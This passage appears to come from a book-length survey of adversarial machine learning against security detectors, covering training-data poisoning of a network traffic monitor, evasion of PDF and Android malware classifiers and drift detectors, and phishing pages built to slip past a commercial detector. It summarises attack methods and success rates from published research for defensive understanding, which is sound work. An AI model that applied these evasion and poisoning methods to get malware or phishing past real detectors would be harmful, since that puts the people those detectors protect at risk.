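Padding does not hide an attack that is conspicuous because of its size. In a denial-of-service attack, the attacker sends a target so much traffic that it can no longer serve anyone else. A flood small enough to look normal would do no damage. But if the monitor keeps learning, the attacker can poison its training data so that it accepts larger floods.

Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) tested this in *Antidote* on a monitor for backbone networks, which carry traffic between cities. They used data from Abilene, a network with 12 nodes across the United States. The monitor received the average traffic volume on 54 links for each five-minute period. These volumes tend to rise and fall together, so the monitor used principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the few directions in which data vary most. It treated variation along these directions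 as normal and flagged a period if the remainder, called the residual, was too large.

If the traffic on two links always rises and falls by the same amount, the normal direction is (1, 1). A flood that adds 10 units to the first link alone leaves a residual of 10/√2, or about 7.1, and a monitor with a threshold of 5 flags it. During training, an attacker can send extra traffic over the first link, and more of it when the link is already busy, so that its traffic swings twice as much as the second link's. The normal direction then becomes (2, 1), and the same flood leaves a residual of 10/√5, or about 4.5, so the monitor misses it.

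The researchers call this extra traffic chaff. Their attacker controls one node and sends chaff along the route he plans to flood later. He can add traffic, but he cannot remove other people's traffic or exceed a link's capacity. Huang and colleagues describe three versions of this attacker. The first knows nothing about the traffic and adds chaff at random, the second can see the traffic entering at his own node, and the third knows the traffic on every link, including future traffic. The third is unrealistic, but it shows how bad the attack could get.

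*Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (Nelson, 2010) describes a one-off attack in which the attacker sends extra traffic, called chaff, for a week, the monitor retrains on that week's data, and the attacker launches the flood the next week. Without chaff, 3.67 per cent of simulated floods escaped detection. When chaff raised average traffic on the affected links by 10 per cent, an attacker who could see only his own node's traffic evaded detection 28 per cent of the time, and one who knew everything did so 38 per cent of the time. With a 30 per cent increase, the fully informed attacker succeeded about 90 per cent of the time, but Nelson thought that much chaff would probably expose him.

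### The boiling frog

The researchers named their slower attack after the folk tale of a frog that does not notice it is being boiled if the water warms slowly enough. The attacker begins with a little chaff and increases the amount every week. The monitor retrains weekly, after discarding any periods it flagged as abnormal. Each week's chaff is only slightly unusual compared with the week before, so most of it stays in the training data and makes the next increase look less unusual.

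Nelson tested four schedules, in which traffic on the attacked links grew by 1, 2, 5 or 15 per cent a week. He also tested them against Antidote, a version of the monitor that sets the threshold differently and uses a form of PCA less sensitive to extreme data.

| Weekly growth | Floods that evaded the original monitor | Floods that evaded Antidote |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Rose gradually over many weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
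| 2% | Over 50% after ten weeks | Under 20% after ten weeks |
| 5% | 50% after three weeks | Peaked after a few weeks, then fell |
| 15% | Over 70% after three weeks | Peaked after a few weeks, then fell |

A one-off attack needed about 18 per cent more traffic to reach the 50 per cent that the 5 per cent schedule reached in three weeks. Three weekly rises of 5 per cent compound to nearly 16 per cent, so the slow attack's final level of traffic is not much lower, although Nelson presents the difference as a large saving for the attacker. The slow attack's main advantage is that traffic never jumps suddenly. On the three slower schedules, the original monitor discarded only about 5 per cent of the chaff. On the fastest, it discarded much more at first but little after a month, because the chaff had distorted its model of normal traffic.

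The one-off attacks used real Abilene traffic, but the slow ones used simulated traffic whose general pattern never changed. Nelson simulated traffic because the real traffic changed so much over six months that the monitor often performed poorly even without an attack. He argues that steady traffic is the best case for the monitor, so an attack that succeeds there should be a concern elsewhere. His argument is reasonable, but the weekly figures may not hold for a real network.

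Antidote did better because it discarded more chaff as the amount grew, but it was slightly less accurate than the original when nobody was attacking. Other kinds of monitor may resist gradual poisoning too. Kravchik and Shabtai (2020) reported in *Can't Boil This Frog* that neural-network detectors in industrial control systems were more robust to poisoning than detectors in other fields.

### The same goal by different means

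The intruder on the file server and the attacker on the backbone both want a monitor to label malicious activity as normal. The intruder changes his behaviour to fit what the monitor has learned, which makes him an exploratory attacker, whereas the attacker on the backbone is causative because he changes what the monitor learns.

Each attacker picks the method that suits his situation. The intruder needs only eight calls and can surround them with padding, but he gets control of the server only after the monitor has finished training. The attacker on the backbone cannot shrink his flood, but he has weeks to prepare and a monitor that retrains on traffic he can influence. To decide whether to protect the training data or look for disguised activity, a defender therefore has to know not only that someone wants to avoid detection, but also what that person wants to do once he is past the monitor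 and what he can change beforehand.

### Recent tests on network traffic

Encryption hides the contents of packets, the small units in which networks carry data, so many newer traffic monitors examine the packets' sizes and the delays between them instead. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) presents NetMasquerade, a program built to get past such monitors. The program has no access to a monitor's design or training data and can observe only whether its traffic gets through. An attacker can usually find this out by sending a test packet and waiting for a reply from the computer on the other side of the monitor.

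The program has two parts. The first is a language model that learned to fill gaps in a traffic flow with plausible values. It was trained on more than a million ordinary flows, with packet sizes and delays in place of words. The second part learns by trial and error where to make changes. At each step it either alters one delay or inserts one extra packet, and the language model supplies the values. The receiving computer discards the extra packets, for example because their sequence numbers are wrong, so they serve the same purpose as Wagner and Soto's failed system calls.

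After each step, the program receives a reward of

*r* = *r*<sub>E</sub> + *β r*<sub>D</sub> + *γ r*<sub>M</sub>.

The first term is the increase in the share of the original packets that get through. The second is −1, a fixed penalty for each change that discourages unnecessary ones. The third depends on the purpose of the attack and keeps the program from evading the monitor by making the traffic harmless. It can be the traffic rate for a flood, or zero for phishing, because the program does not alter the phishing message. *β* and *γ* are the weights of the last two terms.

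Liu and colleagues tested NetMasquerade against six monitors in 80 attack scenarios. It evaded them more than 96.65 per cent of the time with at most ten changes per flow. Some of these monitors had withstood earlier attacks. However, Liu and colleagues assumed that a monitor drops suspicious packets but does not block the address that sent them, reasoning that many innocent users may share one address. If a network did block addresses, the attacker would lose some machines while the program was still learning.

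A defender might look for signs of the disguise. In July 2026, Bunzel and Siwakoti tried this against an existing attack called PANDA in *Detecting Adversarial Evasion Attacks Against Autoencoder-Based Network Intrusion Detection Systems*. They used recorded traffic from household devices such as cameras and smart speakers. The monitor was an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to compress normal traffic and rebuild it. It rebuilds unfamiliar traffic badly, so the size of the error shows how abnormal the traffic is. PANDA turns 235 packets into a black-and-white picture, calculates which changes to the picture would reduce the autoencoder's error, and converts the result back into packets, changing only the delays between them.

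Bunzel and Siwakoti built two detectors. One checks whether the autoencoder's errors are concentrated in the part of the picture that represents delays. It caught 99.7 per cent of 39,058 altered pictures and wrongly flagged only 2 of the same number of unaltered ones. The other, a small autoencoder trained only on delays, caught 98.6 per cent of 1,342 altered samples, with one false alarm. But the first detector caught only 28 and 24 per cent of altered pictures for two types of attack on a smart light bulb.

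These results are little evidence of how the detectors would perform against an attacker who knows about them. Bunzel and Siwakoti assumed that the attacker did not, and they acknowledge that one who adapted could do better, for example by changing something other than the delays. NetMasquerade already inserts packets in addition to changing delays. Bunzel and Siwakoti also found that PANDA's disguise mostly disappeared when they saved the altered traffic as real packets, because the delays had to be rounded to whole microseconds and could not be negative. The first detector was tested on pictures that had never been converted back to packets, and the second on saved packets, many of which the original monitor would probably have flagged anyway.

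### Does imitation limit the harm?

A monitor that an intruder can evade may still be useful if evading it forces him to do less damage. How much less depends on what the monitor measures. If it measures something closely tied to the harm, such as the volume of traffic in a flooding attack, he cannot look normal without giving up most of what he wants. The order of system calls and the delays between packets are much less closely tied to the harm, so he can change them without giving up much. NetMasquerade barely altered the bandwidth distribution of the attacks it disguised, and Wagner and Soto's intruder still got his account with full privileges.

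Imitation can also slow an intruder down, which gives the defender more time to find him by other means. Suppose a thief wants to copy 500 gigabytes of files out of a company, and the monitor does not flag an extra 2 gigabytes a day. He needs 250 days to copy everything without being flagged. If there is a 1 per cent chance each day that someone discovers him in another way, such as by noticing an unfamiliar account, he has only about an 8 per cent chance of finishing. The monitor hardly hinders a thief who wants a single password, because he needs only one day.

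The slow thief could also use the boiling frog method. If the monitor retrains every week and he can raise his daily amount by 5 per cent each time, he finishes in 21 weeks instead of almost 36. His chance of getting all the files before anyone discovers him rises to about 23 per cent.

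## Malware authors whose programs must still work

A malware author who makes one careless edit may end up with a program that crashes when opened and does no harm, because a computer can't work out what the damaged program was supposed to do. Mistakes do less damage to some other attacks. An intruder who copies files too slowly still gets some of them, and someone reading a spam message can guess the meaning of a misspelt word.

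Researchers who count only the files that get past a detector can miss whether those files still work. *Evasion Is Not Enough* (2020) describes an attack on Drebin, a research detector for Android malware. The attack reduced the detection rate by 12 per cent, but it also reduced the share of working apps by 72 per cent. An app that does not run is no threat, so the attack would have been much less useful to a real attacker than it appears from the detection rate alone.

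The detectors in this section use static analysis, meaning they examine a file without running it. A malware author can therefore add material that the detector counts but the computer never uses. Removing material is riskier, because the parts that look suspicious are often the parts the malware needs to do its damage.

### Adding keywords to a malicious PDF

*Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studied detectors of malicious PDF files. A PDF consists of objects, such as pages, comments and scripts, which the file describes with keywords. The detectors counted how often each of about 100 keywords occurred. Removing an object can corrupt the file, but the format lets anyone append a new version with extra objects. The attacker could therefore raise any keyword's count but not lower it.

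Let *x*<sup>0</sup> be the keyword counts of the original file and *g*(*x*) the detector's score for a file with counts *x*. The detector labels a file harmless if its score is below zero. The attacker's problem is to

minimise *g*(*x*), subject to *d*(*x*, *x*<sup>0</sup>) ≤ *d*<sub>max</sub> and *x* ≥ *x*<sup>0</sup>.

Here *d* is the total number of keywords he adds and *d*<sub>max</sub> is the most he is willing to add. This attacker looks for the lowest score he can get within that limit, whereas Lowd and Meek's spammer looked for the message that would pass with the fewest changes.

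The attacker uses gradient descent to choose which keywords to add. At each step he calculates how quickly the detector's score would fall as each keyword's count rose, then raises the count that would lower the score fastest. Against a linear detector this calculation gives the same result at every step, so he keeps adding the same keyword until its count reaches the maximum that the detector records, then moves on to the next best.

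Against a detector with a curved boundary, this method can lead him astray. He may reach a combination of counts unlike any real PDF, where the detector had no examples to learn from and its score means little. He may also get stuck where the score hardly changes whatever he adds. Biggio and colleagues therefore added a term that rewards him for staying near known harmless files:

minimise *g*(*x*) − (*λ*/*n*) Σ exp(−*d*(*x*, *x<sub>i</sub>*)/*h*).

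The sum covers *n* harmless files *x<sub>i</sub>*, *λ* sets how much the attacker cares about resembling them, and *h* sets how quickly the reward fades with distance. With *h* = 10, as in the experiment, a harmless file with identical keyword counts adds 1 to the sum, one that differs by 10 keywords adds about 0.37, and one that differs by 50 adds less than 0.01.

In a demonstration with handwritten digits, the attack without the extra term changed a 3 until the classifier labelled it a 7, although it barely looked like a 7. Adding the term produced an image that looked like a mixture of the two digits.

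For the PDF test, Biggio and colleagues used 500 malicious and 500 harmless files, half of them for training. They set each detector to wrongly flag 0.5 per cent of harmless files. An attacker with perfect knowledge got past a linear detector almost every time by adding only 5 to 10 keywords. A support vector machine with a curved boundary was harder to evade.

Neural networks seemed much more robust when the attacker used plain gradient descent. Their scores were almost flat far from the decision boundary, so the search stopped after a few steps without evading detection. The attacker evaded them far more often after adding the extra term, which steered the search towards known harmless files. The networks had seemed robust largely because the first attack was weak, the same problem that Tramèr and colleagues later found in tests of image classifiers.

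A gray-box attacker, who had limited knowledge of the detector, trained a surrogate model on 100 files, using the labels the detector gave them. The detector had been trained on five times as many files. Without the extra term, this attacker succeeded only slightly less often than one with full knowledge. Training the surrogate on the files' true labels gave similar results, because the detector had labelled almost all of them correctly.

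The experiment changed keyword counts. Biggio and colleagues argue that turning the new counts back into a PDF is straightforward, which is plausible because PDFs are easy to add content to. They warn that this step is much harder when a detector uses more complicated features.

### Why the smallest change is a poor choice

A slight change to the detector's threshold can stop a file that only just passes. An attacker who planned the file on a surrogate model also doesn't know exactly where the real threshold is, so a file that narrowly passes the surrogate may fail against the real detector.

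Suppose a malicious PDF scores 2.9 on the attacker's surrogate, and each added keyword lowers the score by 0.5. A file passes if its score is below 0, so six keywords, which bring it to −0.1, are enough on the surrogate. But suppose the real detector's score may differ from the surrogate's by up to 1 point in either direction, with every value equally likely. The file then has a 55 per cent chance of passing the real detector with six added keywords, 80 per cent with seven and 100 per cent with eight.

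Whether the extra changes are worthwhile depends on how much they burden the attacker. Dalvi's spammer is penalised for every word he changes, so he has good reason to stop as soon as his message passes. An attacker with a malicious PDF can easily add two more keywords, and his whole attack may fail if the file is detected. Biggio and colleagues therefore think it better for the attacker to seek the lowest possible score within whatever limit he has set on his changes.

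A defender who tests a detector only by looking for the smallest successful change learns how close the detector's decision boundary is, but not how much damage a careful attacker could do with up to, say, 20 changes, or whether moving the threshold would stop him.

### Making an Android detector harder to evade

If a few keywords are enough to evade a linear detector, a designer might try to reduce the effect of each one. Demontis, Melis and colleagues (2017), in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!*, tried this with Drebin, which is also linear. Drebin records which items on a long list an app contains, such as a request for permission to send text messages, a call to a sensitive function or a particular web address. Some items come from the manifest, a file that declares what the app needs, and the rest come from the app's code.

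Demontis and colleagues tested five levels of attacker:

| Attacker | What he knows | What he does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-effort | Nothing | Releases the malware unchanged |
| Obfuscation | Nothing about the detector | Disguises the code with a commercial tool meant to protect honest apps from copying |
| Mimicry | The features, and a separate collection of apps | Makes the malware's features resemble those of harmless apps |
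| Limited knowledge | The learning algorithm as well | Trains a surrogate and changes the features with the largest estimated weights |
| Perfect knowledge | The whole detector | Changes the features with the largest real weights |

In one version of the test, the last three attackers could only add features. In another, they could also remove features from the code, but never from the manifest, because an app that no longer requests a permission can't do what the permission allows.

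The hardened detector, Sec-SVM, limits how much any feature can count. An ordinary linear support vector machine chooses its weights *w* to

minimise ½ Σ *w<sub>k</sub>*<sup>2</sup> + *C* Σ max(0, 1 − *y<sub>i</sub>* *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*)).

The first sum keeps the weights small. The second penalises training apps whose score *f*(*x<sub>i</sub>*) is on the wrong side of the boundary or too close to it. The label *y<sub>i</sub>* is 1 for malware and −1 for harmless apps, and *C* balances the two sums. Sec-SVM solves the same problem but also keeps every weight between a lower and an upper limit.

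An attacker who changes *K* features can lower the score by at most *K* times the largest weight. In the experiment, the largest weight was about 2.5 in the ordinary detector and 0.5 in Sec-SVM. If an app is 2.8 points above the threshold, two changes could be enough to evade the ordinary detector, but evading Sec-SVM requires at least six.

Demontis and colleagues used 121,329 harmless and 5,615 malicious apps and set each detector to flag 1 per cent of the harmless ones. Against an attacker with perfect knowledge, Drebin's detection rate fell to 60 per cent after two changes, while the hardened detector, Sec-SVM, fell that far after fifteen. The researchers call this about a tenfold improvement, although the ratio is 7.5. Sec-SVM was slightly less accurate than Drebin when nobody attacked it.

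The obfuscation tool never brought the detection rate below 90 per cent, because it was not designed to evade Drebin and left the manifest mostly intact. The mimicry attacker was less effective than attackers who knew more, but after a great many changes his apps had almost the same features as harmless ones. No choice of weights could then have separated them, so Demontis and colleagues conclude that the designer also needs features that are harder to change.

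The better-informed attackers in this study altered lists of features without rebuilding the apps. Demontis and colleagues argued that changing many features in a real app would be difficult and might break it. Their defence depends heavily on that argument, because forcing an attacker to make fifteen changes helps only if making fifteen is much harder than making two.

### From a list of features to a working app

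*Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues, 2019) examines how to turn a desired list of features back into a working program, a step that such studies leave out. It distinguishes the feature space, which contains the detector's numerical descriptions of files, from the problem space, which contains the files themselves. A detector turns a file into features automatically, but nobody has a general method for doing the reverse.

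They set four requirements for a real attack:

- The attacker must be able to make the edits. He can add code to an app, for example, but can't set an arbitrary feature to an arbitrary value.
- The altered file must behave as the original did, and the attacker should be able to check this with tests.
- The file must look plausible to a person who inspects it.
- The edits must survive preprocessing, such as a program that strips out unused code before the detector sees the file.

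Meeting these requirements usually changes more than the attacker intended. If *x* is the original list of features and *δ* the change he wants, the real file ends up with

*x* + *δ* + *η*,

where *η* stands for the side effects. Suppose he wants a feature that lowers the score by 1.0. The code that contains it also needs a permission that raises the score by 0.3 and a library that lowers it by 0.1, so he gains only 0.8. In another app that already has the permission, the same code would gain him 1.1. This is another reason to aim well below the threshold, since a file that barely passes on paper may fail once the side effects are in.

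Pierazzi and colleagues prove that if no permitted change to the features would fool the detector, no real edit will fool it either. They also prove that if such a change does exist, an attacker who can set each feature to any value without disturbing the others is certain to find a real edit that works. Attackers can come close to this condition with digital images, because they can change each pixel separately, but not with programs. A defender can therefore rely on a proof that no attack exists in the feature space, but a successful attack there does not prove that working malware would evade the detector.

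Pierazzi and colleagues added pieces of code from harmless apps to malicious ones. They put this code behind conditions that are never true but that an analysis program has difficulty resolving. The detector counts the new code, but the phone never runs it, so the malicious part should work as before.

They first collected pieces of code and measured each one's full effect on the features, including side effects. They discarded any piece that made an app look more malicious overall. For each malicious app, they then chose the pieces that lowered its score most, rejecting any that added more than one new permission or any permission that Android classes as dangerous.

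The attacker in this test knew everything about the two detectors, Drebin and Sec-SVM, which were trained on about two-thirds of a collection of some 170,000 apps. In one version he stopped modifying an app as soon as its score fell below the threshold, while in the high-confidence version he continued until the score was well within the range of harmless apps.

Every app that the researchers built evaded the detector, in all four combinations of detector (Drebin or Sec-SVM) and confidence level (low or high). But their editing tool failed on between 10.5 per cent of apps (Drebin, low confidence) and 26.7 per cent (Sec-SVM, high confidence), which the researchers attribute to bugs in the tool. Even if these failures are counted as failed attacks, the attack succeeded on more than 73 per cent of the malware that the detectors had originally caught. Inserting the code took less than 100 seconds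 for most apps and never more than about 33 minutes.

Sec-SVM forced the attacker to change more features, but this took little extra effort because one piece of code can add many features at once. The apps that evaded Sec-SVM also did not look much more unusual than those that evaded Drebin. The number of changed features was therefore a poor measure of the attacker's effort. Sec-SVM also detected less malware before the attack began, catching 4,108 of 5,952 malicious apps, compared with Drebin's 5,330. The researchers attribute part of this gap to how they trained their version of Sec-SVM.

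The evidence that the malware still worked is less direct. Pierazzi and colleagues installed each altered app on a simulated phone and checked that it ran, but they did not test every function. They believed the malicious part survived mainly because they only added code and made sure the added code would not run. That is a good reason, and much better than a list of features alone, but observing each app's malicious behaviour would be more direct evidence.

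Researchers still disagree about which requirements an evasive app must meet. *DroidBreaker* accepts that the app must build and keep its function, but rejects plausibility and resistance to preprocessing as strict conditions. It argues that no machine-learning malware detector yet uses the supposedly trivial preprocessing steps, and that nobody has tested plausibility empirically. Pierazzi and colleagues in effect answer the first point by warning that features that are easy to abuse are usually the first to change when a designer improves a model. This warning matters to an attacker who wants to sell a reliable evasion service, though one who wants to infect phones this week can ignore it.

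### A commercial product with a weakness for one game

In July 2019 two researchers at Skylight Cyber, a security firm in Sydney, showed that adding material to files could also fool a commercial product, BlackBerry's CylancePROTECT, which detects malware on ordinary computers. According to TechTarget's *Researchers fool Cylance AI antimalware with 'simple' bypass*, they found that the detector relied heavily on strings of text inside files and was strongly biased in favour of a particular game. They appended selected strings to malicious files and reported that this got all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 past the detector, and close to 90 per cent of a larger sample of 384.

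The researchers called it a universal bypass. BlackBerry (2019) confirmed the flaw but disputed "universal", saying the technique bypassed one of the product's anti-malware components in certain circumstances. The two descriptions are compatible, because a file could fool the component that scores files before they run and still trigger another protection later. The researchers' percentages don't measure how often that would happen.

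According to CERT/CC, a US centre that publishes notes on software flaws, the company added controls to detect tampering with features before they affected the score, strengthened the model to detect when certain features carried disproportionate weight, and removed the features that were easiest to manipulate. The tampering controls are a real example of the preprocessing that *DroidBreaker* describes as rare in detectors, and the check on disproportionate weight has the same purpose as the limits in Sec-SVM. CERT/CC expected the changes to stop the researchers' strings from working and make similar ones harder to find, but did not expect an easy solution to the general problem.

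### Learning how to choose the edits

An attacker needs a set of possible edits and a strategy for choosing among them. McFadden and colleagues point out that earlier studies often introduced a new set and a new strategy together, so nobody could tell which was responsible for an attack's success. In August 2026 they separated the two by giving every attack in their comparison the same stock of code pieces from harmless Android apps.

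Their own attack, REPLICANT, practises on a surrogate and learns when to risk a query. If the app gets past the surrogate during practice, REPLICANT earns a reward equal to the maximum number of steps in a round. It loses 1 for each piece of code it adds and generally 1 for each query that the surrogate flags. If the maximum is 50 steps, an app that passes after six additions and two flagged queries earns 42. Because REPLICANT practises on many apps, it learns which kinds of addition tend to help, whereas earlier Android attacks started afresh with each app.

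McFadden and colleagues used 224,965 apps from 2021 to 2024, about a tenth of them malicious. They tested the attacks on malware from the year after the target detector's training and allowed each attack 20 queries per app.

When the surrogate was the same type of detector as the target and used the same features, REPLICANT evaded the target 96.6 per cent of the time, using 3.6 queries on average. The older attack by Pierazzi and colleagues, adapted to plan on a surrogate, succeeded 77.7 per cent of the time. Across all pairings of surrogate and target, many of them badly matched, REPLICANT succeeded 78.8 per cent of the time and the older attack 65.2 per cent.

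A version of REPLICANT that chose its additions and queries at random succeeded 59.4 per cent of the time. Most of the attack's success in this test therefore came from the stock of code and the 20 attempts, and learning added about 19 percentage points. The researchers calculated each addition's effect on the features instead of rebuilding every app, so their success rates do not account for failures like those of the earlier editing tool.

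### Hardening, and what undoes it

A defender can use the same program to attack his own detector repeatedly, and use the successful disguises for adversarial training. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Cortellazzi, Quiring and colleagues, 2025), an extended version of the earlier paper, also explored this defence. McFadden and colleagues compared 15 rounds of training against REPLICANT with 15 rounds against the older attack. They let both attacks see the detector's scores, since a defender has full access to his own system. The table shows how often each attack succeeded after the training, averaged over seven types of detector.

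| Attack used for training | REPLICANT's success afterwards | Older attack's success afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| REPLICANT | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| Older attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against REPLICANT gave better protection than training against the older attack, even when the detector then faced the older attack. The older attack picks the additions that look best at the moment, so it produces many similar disguises, and the detector learns to recognise only those. REPLICANT tries many different combinations while it is learning, and the detector trains on all the successful ones.

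Hardening against REPLICANT lowered the detectors' average F1 score in the first month after training from 80.4 to 74.8 out of 100. F1 combines the share of malware that a detector catches with the share of its alarms that are correct. Both the original and the hardened detectors lost accuracy as apps changed, but over three years the hardened ones did slightly better on average.

A larger problem appeared when the attacker gained new edits. McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors using only half of the stock of code. An attacker limited to the same half succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time, but one with the full stock succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time. To gain a new edit, a malware author may need only a piece of code from an app that the defender did not use.

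Routine updates can also weaken the protection. When the researchers updated hardened detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, the detectors coped much better with changes in ordinary software, but the attack's average success rate rose from 0.1 to 19.4 per cent. Adding newly disguised malware to each update reduced it to 0.6 per cent with almost no loss of accuracy. The attacker in this last test used a fixed strategy learned earlier, so the result is little evidence of how the detectors would fare against someone who practises again after every update.

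### A second detector that looks for unfamiliar files

Some defenders run a drift detector alongside the malware classifier. It looks for files unlike those in the training data, however the classifier labels them, and sends the most unusual ones to a human analyst. The attacker then needs a file that the classifier labels harmless and that is similar enough to the training data for the drift detector to pass over it.

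Yang, Lie and Papernot tested this combination in August 2026 on one collection of Windows files and one of Android apps (*Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*). Their attacker had a tenth of the defender's original training files, trained surrogate models on them, and looked for a single set of changes to apply to all his malware. He could increase feature values but not decrease them, and on Windows he could change only 17 of the 2,381 features without risking damage to the file. The analysts examined the 500 most unusual files in a month's collection and blocked any malware among them.

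Larger changes generally worked better against the classifier alone. On Android, attackers succeeded 72.1 per cent of the time when they could add 50 features and 98.9 per cent of the time when they could add 500. On Windows, the success rate rose from 77.7 to 100 per cent as the permitted change grew.

When a drift detector called CADE ran alongside the classifier, making an already large change even larger could make it less successful. CADE compresses each file's features into a shorter description and measures its distance from the centre of each class in the training data. It flags a file as unusual if the file is far from every centre. A very large change can move a file so far past all the known harmless files that it is flagged.

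In a simplified picture, all files lie on a line, with malware centred on 6, harmless files centred on 0, and the classifier's boundary at 3. Each change moves a malicious file one step down from 6. After four changes it is at 2, and the classifier labels it harmless. After six it is at 0, among typical harmless files. After twelve it is at −6, where the classifier is even more confident that it is harmless, but CADE sends it to an analyst because it is 6 steps from the nearest centre.

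Another drift detector, Transcendent, responded differently. It assesses a file partly by its distance from a boundary between the classes, so it would treat the file at −6 as a particularly clear example of a harmless one. In some of the tests against Transcendent, the large changes that made the classifier most confident worked better than changes aimed at the centre of the harmless files. An attacker who doesn't know which drift detector he faces therefore can't rely on making the largest change he can.

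Yang and colleagues worked with features rather than rebuilding the files, although they restricted the attacker to changes they considered safe. Their attacker planned each change to either fool a surrogate classifier or approach the centre of the harmless files, but never both. The formula in the PDF study had already combined these aims by lowering the score while rewarding closeness to known harmless files. An attacker who did the same might do better against CADE than those Yang and colleagues tested.

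A malware author would still have to produce a file that both resembles real harmless files and does its harm. In their PDF study, Biggio and colleagues suggested that designers could exploit this by building detectors that treat a file as suspicious if it is unlike the harmless files in the training data, though they expected this to cause more false positives. In the test by Yang and colleagues, analysts had to examine 500 of 6,212 Windows files in a month, or about one in twelve.

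## Phishers facing a commercial detector

Unlike malware, which can do damage whatever it looks like, a phishing page has to look right to a person. Phishers copy the login pages of banks, shops and email services, lure people to the copies and collect the passwords they type. A detector often examines the page before the visitor sees it. The phisher therefore has to change the copy enough that the detector doesn't recognise it as an imitation and block it, but not so much that the visitor becomes suspicious and leaves.

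Researchers played the attacker in most of the experiments described so far. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) looked for evidence of what criminals do. The gradients in the title are the calculations that Biggio and colleagues used to choose which keywords to add to a malicious PDF. Apruzzese's team first searched the AI Incident Database, which held more than 1,600 reports of AI failures. A search for "evasion" returned two reports, and a search for "adversarial machine learning" returned six. The team then examined pages that a security company's phishing detector had trouble classifying.

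### How the detector judges a page

The company's detector uses several image classifiers, each for a different task, such as identifying a logo's brand, comparing the page's appearance with that of known sites, or finding text boxes. Together they produce a score for how likely the page is to be phishing. The detector blocks or allows most pages automatically and sends the uncertain ones to human analysts, whose decisions help improve it.

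Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, describe the steps of a similar detector at a company they call Sigma. It compares each page with stored pages from well-known brands. If the page is identical to a stored one, the detector treats it as harmless. Otherwise it finds the brand that the page most resembles and acts on how confident it is in the match:

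- If confidence is high, it labels the page phishing, because a page that looks almost exactly like PayPal's but isn't PayPal's is probably an imitation.
- If confidence is low, it labels the page harmless, because the page probably belongs to some business it doesn't know.
- If confidence is in between, it puts the page in a queue for the analysts. Visitors can still open the page, because blocking it might be a false alarm.

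A phisher learns very little from a commercial detector. According to Apruzzese and colleagues, he would have to subscribe to the company's product, open his own page and wait to see whether the company eventually added it to a blocklist. Lowd and Meek's spammer needed thousands of quick answers, which this phisher cannot get.

### A hundred evasive pages

In July 2022 the detector examined hundreds of thousands of pages. Apruzzese and colleagues looked only at those connected with the 40 domains that phishers imitated most often. The detector had marked 9,174 of these pages as uncertain. Two of the researchers went through screenshots of them, looking for possible adversarial examples, which are inputs altered to make a model misjudge them. They stopped when they had found 100, after about 4,600 pages.

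So only about one in 46 uncertain pages looked like an attempt at evasion. The detector was uncertain about the rest because they were unlike anything in its training data. For example, some companies had a new logo or, like Netflix, kept changing their background pictures. Draganovic and colleagues later cited the month's total as over 9,000 "evasions", which is misleading if the word suggests that phishers were trying to fool the detector each time.

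The researchers then sorted the 100 pages by tactic. The counts add up to 147 because some pages used more than one.

| What the phisher did | Pages |
|---|---|
| Changed the style of the company's name | 25 |
| Blurred the logo | 23 |
| Cropped the image | 20 |
| Left out the company's name | 16 |
| Left out the logo | 13 |
| Used a different logo | 12 |
| Stretched the logo | 11 |
| Used several forms or images | 10 |
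| Added a pattern to the background | 8 |
| Disguised words connected with logging in | 6 |
| Masked part of the image | 3 |

Many of these changes stop software from reading the text in a picture. A person can still read a blurred or stretched company name, but a program that tries to recognise the letters may fail. Phishers have used such tricks for decades. Six of the pages, which had neither a logo nor a company name, took even less effort.

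Phishers didn't need to calculate anything about the detector to use these tactics. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that the tactics took little effort, were effective and were unlikely to come from gradient calculations. They acknowledge that they cannot be certain, since the only sure way to know how someone made a page is to ask that person. The website of *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* provides all 100 screenshots, so other people can check the classification.

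### Pages that never reached the analysts

The sample contains only pages that the detector scored as uncertain. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detector like Sigma's blocks pages with a score above 80, allows those below 30 and sends the rest to a queue for analysts. A close but imperfect copy of a login page scores 95, and the detector blocks it. A copy with a blurred logo scores 60 and goes into the queue. A more skilful phisher's copy scores 10, so the detector allows it, no analyst sees it, and a search of the queue will miss it.

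Phishers who optimised their pages against a surrogate model would not know the real detector's thresholds, so some of their pages would probably score between those thresholds. If 3 per cent of the evasive pages in the queue had been recognisably optimised, a random sample of 100 would have had about a 95 per cent chance of including at least one. Such pages were therefore probably rare in the queue. But the reviewers looked at screenshots, and may not have noticed changes to a few pixels.

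A phisher can also delay when a page appears, which Yuan, Rado and colleagues propose in *I can't recognize (yet)* as a way to defeat visual detectors. If the detector takes its screenshot too early, the image may contain nothing that resembles a known brand. Sigma's detector would presumably give such a page a low score and allow it, so analysts wouldn't find this simple trick in their queue either.

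The study's title also makes a narrower claim than it may seem to, because an attacker can optimise without gradients by making random changes, keeping those that help and repeating. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) makes this point in response to the argument about real attackers, noting that they might use fuzzing, which means trying many variations automatically. Such an attacker would still need to measure whether each change helped, using either the real detector or a surrogate.

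There is still little evidence of real attackers using gradients. In May 2026, *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* repeated that there was no concrete evidence of anyone using them to evade a network intrusion monitor, but it cited earlier work by Apruzzese and colleagues for this claim and did not report a new search.

The phishers may also have used simple methods because the detector didn't require harder ones. Phishers who can get a page past a detector by cropping a logo have no reason to train a surrogate model, even if they know how. The 100 pages show what was enough to confuse this detector in July 2022, but they are much weaker evidence of what phishers would do if blurring and cropping stopped working.

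### Facebook's four layers

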